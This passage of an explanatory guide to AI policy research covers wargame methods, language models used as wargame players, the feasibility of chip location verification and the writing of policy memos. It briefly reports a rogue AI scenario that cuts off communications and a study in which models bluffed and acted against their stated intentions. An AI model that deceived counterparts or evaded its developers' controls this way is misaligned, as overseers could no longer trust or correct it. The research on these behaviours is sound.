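| 29 | 90% |

Groups are the right unit to count, not players, because people around one table hear the same arguments and follow the same persuasive colleague. Treating fifty players who all agreed as independent would wrongly raise the lower bound to 94 per cent. Even the 47 per cent figure assumes that the groups are a random sample of those who might face the crisis, and RAND's were not.

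A single run of a wargame can be enough to identify a possible problem. In one run of Robot Insurgency, players pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the telephone and internet links needed to organise a response. Three other groups missed this, but it is still worth following up because engineers can check it without holding another game.

### How the design can decide the result

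A wargame's scenario can determine some of its findings in advance. Robot Insurgency begins by hiding who carried out the attack, so players predictably wanted better attribution. Notetakers looked for capabilities and plans that players wanted, including ones their discussion only implied, so the report was bound to list both. But the players themselves worked out why the responses to China, terrorists and a rogue AI exclude each other, which was not in the scenario. A reader can identify the findings that came from the players by asking which ones nobody could have written after reading only the script.

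The rules of a wargame can build its designers' assumptions into the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that pausing AI development often led to better outcomes in Intelligence Rising. But the designers and facilitators decided how a pause would affect safety, so this finding partly reflects their existing beliefs.

The choice of players matters just as much. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in another report from the *Infinite Potential* series, describe six runs of a scenario in which China announces a $200 billion project to achieve AGI within a year. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive responses. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. Researchers could therefore get either recommendation by choosing whom to invite. Asking players for their views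 before the game would at least let readers see how far the result depends on those views.

Umpires have even more direct influence. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American military exercise, the enemy force led by the retired general Paul Van Riper sank much of the American fleet in simulation. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what Van Riper's force could do because thousands of people still had exercises to complete, but this made the eventual American victory weak evidence.

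*Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) warns that umpires could steer a game towards a result a sponsor wants, for instance to justify a weapons programme. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017) advises organisers to let sponsors play the adversary, but never their own side or the umpire, and to have an independent board review the game. It also advises keeping the design as close as possible to the sponsor's preconceptions without letting them drive the analysis, which seems very hard to do.

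RAND paid for Robot Insurgency from its own income and donations, so no client commissioned it. One finding of the European exercises was that governments need independent capacity to test AI models. The finding is plausible, but readers should know that one of the partners in the exercises, the UK AI Security Institute, does such testing itself.

Outsiders can detect such problems only if they can see the data. GAO identified 13 quality principles that American defence organisations commonly use for wargames, but it also found barriers to obtaining data from past games and no standard training for people who run wargames. It made ten recommendations. The Navy, Air Force and Space Force have since carried out those on training, but the one on sharing data was still open in December 2025.

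### Adding a comparison

Goldblum and Reddie object most strongly to games that people play once and then cite as evidence of cause and effect. If a crisis escalates in a game where officials use AI advice, nobody knows whether it would have escalated without the advice. They propose running the same game several times with the feature in question and several times without it, and assigning players at random. In their own game, SIGNAL, only some players receive cards for low-yield nuclear weapons. The results gave some support to the theory that such weapons make nuclear use more likely.

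Robot Insurgency could become an experiment of this kind. Smith and colleagues suggest that players in future runs might be able to trace the attack quickly. Suppose eight groups are randomly assigned, four with this ability and four without, and all four with it choose to cooperate with China while none of the others do. If the ability made no difference, this split would occur by chance once in 70 times. If three groups with the ability and one without it cooperated, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction 24 per cent of the time.

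Small experiments can therefore detect only very large effects, and even eight runs would need at least 80 players. The scenario must also stay the same across runs. RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion, which is sensible when looking for ideas but makes the groups harder to compare.

Lamparth and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. Some learned that a new AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was less accurate, and the training of its crew also varied. Neither difference detectably affected the teams' choices, but China's behaviour in the second half of the exercise did affect them. Even with 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a real effect. If the teams were evenly split, a comparison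 of 24 with 24 would miss a real difference between 40 and 60 per cent about seven times in ten.

With random assignment, a researcher can show that a feature of the game changed what players did, but still has to argue that officials would react the same way in a real crisis. Goldblum and Reddie acknowledge that strict controls can reduce realism and players' freedom, which are the main reasons for using a game instead of a survey.

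### Preparing people instead of predicting

Many people who run games would reply that prediction was never the aim. Girven, writing about RAND's series after 52 runs of nine scenarios, says the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". On this view, a game succeeds if it reveals a question nobody had asked, or if officials who first meet during it later know whom to call. An agency that writes a shutdown plan after an exercise may benefit even if the real crisis is quite different from the scenario.

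This is a good defence of most of what RAND has published, and it explains why RAND spread its runs over nine scenarios instead of repeating one. But two uses of the results need representative players and comparisons, so the defence does not cover them. Girven also calls the runs a growing "empirical base" for understanding how people reason about AGI, and Smith and colleagues say that RAND will look for trends across enough runs to judge which policies are best.

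Researchers can also test whether exercises make participants better prepared. An agency could randomly assign half of its volunteers to an exercise now and the other half to one in six months, then compare the two groups on a short emergency drill before the second group's exercise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report an impression that Intelligence Rising greatly changed some players' beliefs, but they leave the measurement to a separate study.

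A wargame can change players' beliefs without making them more accurate. The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, to show players that it might come sooner than they thought. Real progress turned out to be closer to the game's pace than the designers had expected. If it had been slow, the game would have left players with a vivid false impression.

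### Language models as players

Senior officials have little time to play wargames, so researchers have tried using language models in their place. Lamparth and colleagues ran their game with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, asking each model to simulate a whole team. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did; the number was ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The simulated discussions lacked real disagreement. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. When the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often.

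Those models are now outdated, as are those in *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a test of strategic reasoning based on wargames. The best of its three models, DeepSeek R1, scored nearly 29 points below the weakest human group. Newer models reason far better, but this does not make them better substitutes for officials. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, the oldest and weakest model matched the humans on more actions than the other models did.

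In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models bluffed and reasoned about each other's beliefs. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but never chose to accommodate an opponent or withdraw.

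Against other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 per cent of its games with one. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, such as what was at stake, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. No people played, so the game cannot show whether human leaders would have backed down. Payne argues that such simulations are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

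According to an article from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, the most important data a wargame produces are the human players' decisions and the reasons for them. A game without human players lacks these data, which is a problem unless the research question is how AI systems themselves behave. Governments that might take advice from AI in a crisis have good reason to ask that question, and Payne's games provide direct evidence on it for the three models tested.

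Models can also help prepare games for people. A team could run a draft scenario with several models to find confusing instructions or an option so attractive that everyone takes it, then use the officials' two hours for the corrected version. Lamparth and colleagues ran 80 simulated games for each set-up. If a model made the same choice in all 80, the lower bound on how often it would make that choice would be about 96 per cent, but this would apply only to that model under those instructions.

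## Testing whether a proposal is technically feasible

Many AI policies assume that a technology works, as the selective shutdown in the Robot Insurgency exercise did. A feasibility study tests that assumption in seven steps:

1. State what the policy needs the technology to do, precisely enough that a test could prove it wrong.
2. Set the threat model, which says who might try to defeat the safeguard and with what resources.
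3. List the assumptions and find the weakest.
4. Rate how mature the technology is.
5. Estimate the cost and the time.
6. Build a prototype, or cite one and explain what it tested.
7. Say before testing what result would show that the proposal is infeasible.

A proposal to check the location of AI chips has gone through most of these steps in public. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers move them through other countries. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate of 100,000 smuggled chips in 2024, within a range of tens of thousands to a million. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets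 Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that smuggling does happen.

### What the policy needs, and who might cheat

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes between confirming that a chip is not in a restricted country and finding a chip anywhere in the world. Enforcing export controls requires only the first. The second is much harder, and spotting a large undeclared cluster would take a precision of a few kilometres. A researcher who confuses the two could reject the policy for lacking a capability it doesn't need.

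Remote use is a separate problem. If a Chinese company rents chips in a Malaysian data centre, a location check will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued separate rules on remote access in November 2026.

IAPS borrows three categories for its threat model:

- Minimally adversarial users, such as American technology companies, spend little on cheating and badly want to avoid discovery.
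- Covertly adversarial users, such as international shell companies, will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden.
- Openly adversarial users, such as rogue states, will spend very heavily and don't mind discovery.

Smugglers often use shell companies that legally import chips into a third country, relabel them, ship them to China and then disappear, IAPS researcher Erich Grunewald told Transformer. A company that plans to disappear has less to fear from discovery than the middle category implies, so a study should also consider what happens after the check exposes it.

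This threat model rules out relying on satellite navigation, because GPS signals are easy to forge and often do not reach chips inside a data centre. IAPS therefore favours measuring signal delay.

### What a signal delay can prove

A "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip. The chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond (ms), and they have to go both ways:

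maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in ms / 2

A round trip of 10 ms allows 5 ms each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Every further millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the limit, whether it comes from travel, queueing or the chip computing its reply.

Radio signals can travel almost as fast as light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Using that speed raises the limit for a 10 ms reply to 1,500 kilometres, but nobody can beat it. The choice matters where a restricted place is close by, as in these examples based on distances that IAPS gives:

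| Landmark | Place to rule out | Distance | Longest acceptable round trip, fibre | Longest acceptable round trip, speed of light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | About 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |
| Seoul, South Korea | Qingdao, China | About 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |

If a chip answers a server in Seoul after 5 ms, and the signal travels at the speed of light in fibre, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away, which rules out Qingdao. If the signal could travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 750 kilometres and the chip could be in Qingdao.

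A slow reply proves much less, because a nearby chip may have a bad connection. IAPS gives the example of data sent from Moscow to New York, which might travel 11,050 kilometres through Stockholm and Munich instead of the direct 7,500. A user can also delay a reply on purpose, but cannot make a signal arrive before it could have covered the distance. The check can therefore show that a chip is within a certain distance, but not exactly where it is. Using several landmarks narrows the area to where their circles overlap. Some methods estimate locations with a median error under 10 kilometres, but they assume that delays reflect distance. A cheating user can mislead these estimates, though the maximum distance still holds.

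### The weakest assumption

The physics is sound, but the check works only if the chip's secret key stays inside the chip, chips that haven't been smuggled reply quickly enough, smuggled chips reply at all, and somebody investigates failed checks.

The secret key is reasonably well protected. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia stores it on the chip, where it is very small and difficult to remove. IAPS still expects that moderately and highly skilled adversaries could manipulate the system. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that draft American legislation did not specify how to verify locations if someone compromised the chip's secure area.

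The assumption about honest chips is weaker. IAPS experimented with real network delays and concluded that the strict speed-of-light limit might wrongly fail nearby chips more than half of the time. Suppose officials check 100,000 chips, of which 1,000 are smuggled, and all the smuggled ones fail. If half of the honest chips also fail, only 2 per cent of the 50,500 failures are smuggled chips. If 1 per cent of honest chips fail, about half of the failures are smuggled chips. Chips in one data centre share a connection and tend to fail together, so a single visit could clear thousands of them. IAPS suggests that calibrating the landmarks could reduce the problem but needs more work.

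Smuggled chips may never reply to the check. Officials then learn that a chip is missing only if they have a register of who bought it and where it should be. They also need investigators, and AI Frontiers describes the responsible agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, as sorely underfunded. If the register or the investigators are missing, even a technically perfect check will catch few smugglers.

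### Maturity, cost and the H100 demonstration

Engineers often rate a technology's maturity by its technology readiness level (TRL), on a scale from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (proven in use). A rating needs to specify the conditions of use, because a lock can be ready for a bicycle shed without being ready for a bank.

Researchers have demonstrated delay checks on Nvidia's H100 chips, using servers from Google's cloud service, according to Transformer. This shows that a chip already on the market can prove its identity and answer a timed message, apparently without new hardware. The demonstration does not show how often honest data centres would fail the check, or whether a smuggler could defeat it. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* cites two people with knowledge of Google's operations who say the company already tracks the location of its own AI chips. Google is unlikely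 to evade its own tracking, so this too is evidence about cooperative users. Delay checks might fairly be rated at technology readiness level 7 or above for cooperative users and 4 to 6 for covert adversaries.

Published cost estimates differ considerably. IAPS thinks a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer attributes another estimate to IAPS, of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Over three years, $1 million would pay for only 13 such servers, with nothing left for software. The lower figure could still be right if the scheme used a few landmarks around high-risk countries instead of covering the whole world. Transformer also describes the $1 million as the cost of rolling out a firmware update, which is narrower than what IAPS wrote.

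This disagreement hardly affects the decision. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months, so even $12.5 million a year is small by comparison. Costs that neither estimate clearly includes, such as investigators' salaries and sales lost because some customers do not want tracked chips, are probably larger.

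Estimates of the time needed depend on whether software changes are enough. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, while major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years.

A pilot in a few countries could settle much of this if its organisers decided beforehand what would count as failure. They might, for example, call the scheme infeasible in its current form if more than 5 per cent of honest data centres still failed after calibration, or if a hired team got a chip outside the permitted distance to pass. If such a chip passed under the strict limit, something else must have answered for it, because nothing travels faster than light. Even if 29 independent attempts to cheat all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 10 per cent, and real smugglers would copy any method that worked.

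### The dispute over the Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House six days later. The bill would require a way to verify the location of export-controlled chips. In July 2025, industry bodies including the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a technical review before any legislation.

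In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. ForkLog's *Nvidia to Track Chips Amid Smuggling Allegations to China* (2025) relays a Reuters report that the company had developed technology to verify where its processors are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

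Three months later, in March 2026, the SIA opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". By then, researchers had tested delay checks on the H100 and the association's best-known member had announced a tool, so the phrase was hard to defend as a description of tracking in general. It was more defensible as an objection to legally requiring tracking on every company's chips, since other manufacturers might have had nothing comparable.

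In November, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review about private talks with Nvidia. He said that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing", and the company did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) dates the magazine's article to 12 November.

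Even if Foster remembers the conversation accurately, it is unclear what Nvidia said it could do. According to Newsroom America, the bill would accept facility inspections, company attestations or location signals. Nvidia could certainly arrange inspections, so "we can do this" doesn't necessarily mean that it could make delay checks work against smugglers. Foster's account is good evidence that Nvidia saw no technical barrier to complying with the bill, but weaker evidence that it could comply in the strictest way.

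Nvidia's later actions are better evidence because they are public. On 30 November it said it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to use Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool already monitored more than 100,000 chips. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the tool uses communication delays and data from the servers. Three days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" the tool to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

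The descriptions "new" and "untested" are therefore out of date for Nvidia's chips. But the 100,000 figure covers customers who agreed to monitoring, and it doesn't show how many smuggled chips the tool has found. Publishing the number of failed checks and the causes investigators found would be more informative than another count of monitored chips.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. It was one of three chip-security bills that negotiators might add to the annual defence authorisation act. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of restrictions on chip sales to China that committee members want in the act, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

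The argument about feasibility could continue even if the bill becomes law. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require security mechanisms "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Under that wording, a company could argue that delay checks were not yet feasible on that date and offer inspections instead.

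### Four meanings of "feasible"

The two sides often disagree because they use one word for different claims:

| Meaning | Question | Evidence on chip location |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Do the laws of nature allow it? | Yes, since a distant chip cannot reply faster than light |
| Engineering | Can existing chips do it when users may cheat? | Shown for cooperative users, unproven for determined smugglers |
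| Cost | Is it worth the price? | Servers are cheap; investigations and lost sales may not be |
| Politics | Will governments require it and customers accept it? | Unsettled in Congress, and Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips |

Supporters tend to present evidence that a proposal is feasible in one sense as if it showed that the proposal is feasible in another. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, writes that Nvidia has already called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". AI Frontiers reports that the system Nvidia called feasible would transmit "limited telemetry—including information on location and system configuration". A chip that transmits its location is easier to build than one that can prove its location to a suspicious official. The CAIS Action Fund also cites the H100 prototypes, which exist but do not show that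 the system resists cheating.

Opponents do the same in the other direction. Trade associations said that the technology must be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it. That complaint is fair, though it doesn't rule out a smaller pilot first. Some of the industry's main worries are also commercial. Nvidia fears that overseas customers will distrust tracked chips, and CSIS warns that badly designed rules could erode trust in American technology. These concerns about cost and politics are serious, but they don't affect whether the check works.

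The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, stresses that companies could choose any technologically feasible method, possibly including inspections. This flexibility makes the bill easier to comply with, but supporters cannot claim that it would provide the security of delay checks, because it might accept a weaker method.

Researchers can avoid the problem by stating a specific claim instead of calling a proposal "feasible". For example, they can replace "location verification is feasible" with "a delay check can show that a cooperative data centre's H100 is within 1,000 kilometres of a server", which an engineer can test. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and verify the licence before the chip could connect. Supporters would need new evidence that this can be done, because the H100 demonstration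 did not test a system that can stop a chip from running.

### Rating twenty hardware mechanisms

Chip location is one of many proposals that rely on hardware. Ansari lists 20 such mechanisms for monitoring computing, verifying what developers claim or enforcing limits, and grades them on a scale adapted from TRLs:

| Grade | TRL | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | A functional prototype or production system exists |
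| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no fundamental research |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Technically plausible, but no working prototype exists |
| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear route to a product |

Cloud companies' billing records get the top grade because the companies already keep them. They show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but they miss companies that own their chips and customers who split work between providers.

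Some mechanisms get different feasibility grades for different conditions, which is good practice. For example, software that recognises AI training from signs such as power use has reached 95 per cent accuracy. Ansari rates it as currently deployable where users cooperate, but only as near-term where they might disguise their work, because nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion.

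A single grade can also hide what the obstacle is, so readers should use the explanation along with the grade. Ansari rates identity checks on large cloud customers as near-term, although they are technically simple for any one provider. The difficulty is getting providers to share information, which engineering won't solve. Power monitoring is currently deployable for coarse detection, but no published study measures how often it would misclassify a climate simulation as AI training.

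Metering inside chips, which would count the operations a chip performs, requires R&D. One design would put 10,000 small security blocks on a chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors. The blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion, so space is unlikely to be the obstacle. The H100 already has counters that record operations, but engineers built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone who wants to falsify the count.

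Ansari based the grades on published work and used the more cautious grade when sources disagreed. Published work would not cover secret government or company prototypes, so some grades may be too low.

### Pessimistic assumptions in studies of treaty verification

Ansari's finding that treaties most need the least mature tools applies to cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model and to limits enforced by hardware, as well as to meters inside chips. A domestic regulator can often rely on a company's records and punish it for lying, but a treaty's members may distrust each other's records and have no court to enforce the rules. A state also has far more resources for cheating than a company does.

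Time is also short for hardware rules, which are practical partly because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari expects that concentration to weaken in roughly the time it would take to develop and deploy the mechanisms. If other countries build their own factories before the new chips arrive, the rules may cover only part of the supply.

Two reports from 2025 reach more optimistic conclusions, and they deal with the risk of failure differently. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, yet finds that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative advances. This can be consistent with Ansari's finding, because an agreement may not need the most ambitious hardware, and data centres can install monitoring equipment outside the chips.

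*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, instead assumes that some methods may fail and combines six largely independent ones. These are security features in chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Many of the technologies still need building or testing. If each method had a 50% chance of detecting a violation and all six were fully independent, all six would miss it one time in 64. But a government that hid an entire data centre might defeat several methods at once, which would make the chance of a miss much higher.

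Pessimistic assumptions strengthen a finding that a plan is feasible, because the plan should also work in better conditions, but they weaken a finding that it is infeasible. For example, a plan that fails only when five independent things all go badly, each with a 10 per cent chance, fails once in 100,000 times. A researcher who wants to show that a treaty cannot be verified should therefore make generous assumptions about the technology and show that verification fails anyway.

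## Writing memos, briefs and rapid responses under time pressure

Officials usually learn about research, such as a study of whether chip tracking works, from a document of a few pages, often within days of a new bill or order. The writer has to decide quickly what to leave out and how much to claim.

### What each document is for

A memo helps one person make one decision. An aide who must tell a member of Congress by Thursday whether to support a bill needs the options and a recommendation, but not necessarily the background. A brief is for many readers who may have no decision due, so it explains an issue and leaves more of the judgement to them. A consultation response answers an agency's questions, ideally with wording the agency could adopt. A same-week analysis explains what has just changed and what nobody knows yet.

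The 2025 consultation on the US AI Action Plan shows why a response should open with its main request. Reading all 10,068 posted comments at ten minutes each would take one person 1,678 hours, or 42 working weeks. The government published the plan on 23 July, less than 19 weeks after the deadline for comments. A team could divide the work, but ten minutes is not long for a comment of up to 15 pages.

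Comments on a draft are most useful when they identify a clause that someone can change. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies one in a framework that required the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline, so the rule's effect would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff. A drafter can respond by changing the deadline or funding more staff.

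### How to build a memo

Eugene Bardach, who taught at Berkeley's public policy school, sets out eight steps in *A Practical Guide for Policy Analysis*: define the problem, assemble evidence, construct alternatives, select criteria, project outcomes, confront the trade-offs, decide, and tell the story. Bardach advises students to include letting present trends continue as an alternative, and to avoid writing a solution into the definition of the problem. A finished memo reverses much of this order, because a busy reader wants the decision and the recommendation first. It needs six parts:

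1. The decision, who will make it, and when.
2. The options, including doing nothing.
3. The criteria, chosen to fit what the reader wants to achieve.
4. The recommendation, as an action the reader can take.
5. The writer's confidence in each main claim, and what would change the advice.
6. The main objection, in words its supporters would accept.

*Check Before Launch*, a memo from the American think tank Third Way, has most of these. It recommends compulsory vetting of the most powerful AI models, suggests either CAISI or independent verification organisations to do it, and lists five criteria for a credible system. But one of the criteria is that vetting must be mandatory, which rules out the current voluntary system before any comparison. The memo also objects that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small to assess models systematically. That is a good argument for a larger budget, which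 a voluntary system could also have.

### Whether briefs change what people do

Experiments suggest that policy briefs can shape opinions, within limits. *What Difference Does a Policy Brief Make?* (Beynon et al., 2012) randomly assigned people to read either a brief on farming and nutrition or an unrelated one. The farming brief helped people with no opinion form one that matched the evidence, but it did little to change existing opinions.

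Hjort and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested whether research changes policymakers' actions as well as their beliefs. They invited randomly chosen Brazilian mayors to a session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Attending made a mayor's municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. This result may not extend to laws on frontier AI, which are more expensive and controversial than reminder letters.

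Strong evidence is often not enough to get even a cheap measure adopted. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 trials of small changes to how American cities communicate with residents. The cities adopted the changes from 27 per cent of the trials, and the strength of the evidence hardly predicted which changes they adopted. They were much more likely to adopt a change to a letter or message they already sent than to introduce a new one.

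None of these experiments was about AI, but they suggest writing early, before readers have made up their minds, and recommending something the readers' office can do through its normal work. They also suggest that mistakes in an early memo are hard to undo, because a correction has to change an opinion the memo created.

Influence is hard to detect outside experiments. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws in its submission on the AI Action Plan, and the plan told agencies to consider states' AI rules when awarding funds. Other companies and groups wanted something similar, so the resemblance does not show that the submission made a difference.

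### What speed costs, and what delay costs

Legislators can move faster than a careful study. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on 4 June that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had drafted a frontier AI bill called the Great American AI Act. The Institute for Law & AI explained at the time that the draft was meant to attract comments. Trahan and Obernolte introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. A three-month study begun on the day of the draft would have finished six weeks after that.

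Whether to wait for a longer study depends on how likely the decision is to stay open and how much harm wrong advice would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-week memo gives the right advice 80 per cent of the time and a three-month study 95 per cent. If right advice is worth 1 and wrong advice −1, the memo is worth 0.80 − 0.20, or 0.60. If the decision is still open in three months with probability q, the study is worth q × (0.95 − 0.05), or 0.90q, so it is better only if q is above 67 per cent. If wrong advice is instead worth −3, the memo is worth 0.20 and the study 0.80q, so the study is better whenever q is above 25 per cent.

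Some questions stay open after a law passes. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) examines how California should implement SB 53, its frontier AI law. The 13-author report appeared about a year after the law passed, when California was still making the choices the report discusses.

These are reasonable budgets for a small team:

| Time | What it can support | Checking that fits |
|---|---|---|
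| A day | What changed, who is affected, what is unknown | Read the clauses discussed and their definitions; check every number; one outside reader for an hour |
| A week | A choice between existing options | Read the whole text; redo the calculations; call someone likely to disagree |
| Three months | A brief with a literature review and interviews | Several outside readers; a second person to code a sample; comments from the people criticised |
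| A year | New data or a large synthesis | Several rounds of review; an independent repeat of the main analysis |

Even the one-day version should include reading the primary text, checking every number, getting one outside reader, and stating a level of confidence. Summaries are a poor substitute for the text. For example, Roll Call found that a sponsor's document described state laws as "federalized" under the June draft, a distinction the bill did not make.

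Checking numbers is quick and catches many errors. If a memo contains 20 figures and each has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 33 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁰). If the writer spends three minutes on each figure, one hour in total, and catches nine errors in ten, that chance falls to 4 per cent. The outside reader should know the subject but not the draft, and it is useful to ask them which sentence an opponent would attack first. Stating the level of confidence takes one line, and without it the reader cannot tell a guess from a finding.

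### Responding to Anthropic's draft bill

On Friday 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

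By Monday, Hashim (2026) had published a detailed critique, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Preparation made this speed possible. The FRONTIER Act had been public since July, so Hashim could compare the draft with it. Anthropic also said that the bill contained proposals it had promoted since June, so a group that had studied them over the summer would have needed only to look for differences.

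An analyst has to read the words around a number. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) and Anthropic's draft both use the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The Act uses them to define "catastrophic risk", which has to be "foreseeable and material", while Anthropic's draft used them as a condition for stopping a model and required the danger to be imminent.

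Hashim's other claims are harder to assess. He claimed that the draft arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. That depends partly on whether export controls lawfully cover access to AI models, which no court had decided. Hashim also warned that the bill could "slam" the window for AI policy shut. The window was still open seven weeks later, when three stronger bills were under consideration and Hashim called their arrival "an immensely positive sign". An analysis written in the same week as the event should state how likely such an outcome is, and by what date.

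Anthropic changed its position the day after the critique appeared. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was "not precise enough". Anyone who had published on Monday needed to add a dated note about the change the next day.

A group can reduce the risk of such surprises by first publishing a short version limited to what the text establishes, then a longer one a week later. Both should include the date, the version of the bill they describe and a list of changes since publication.

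### How quickly an analysis goes out of date

The FRONTIER Act went through three versions in 24 weeks. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the June draft with state laws and described the draft's three-year ban on state rules for developing AI models. The July text made some of the comparison outdated, including its points about revenue and harm from a "single incident".

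*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explained the July bill's new structure. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report on it. Stricter duties applied to "large" developers, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The strictest applied to "very large" developers, for which the thresholds were $5 billion and $10 billion respectively. About five companies fell into the top group. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, gives the maximum fine in that version as $1 million per violation per day. Trahan released a summary of another version on 19 November, so anyone who quotes these figures now needs to check whether the new version keeps them.

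Writers in a hurry can get even simple facts wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says Trahan and Obernolte introduced the July bill on a Tuesday. They announced it on a Thursday, and the text on Trahan's website is time-stamped Wednesday. The mistake doesn't weaken the group's argument, but it makes a careful reader wonder whether the other facts are right.

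### A one-page memo on three bills

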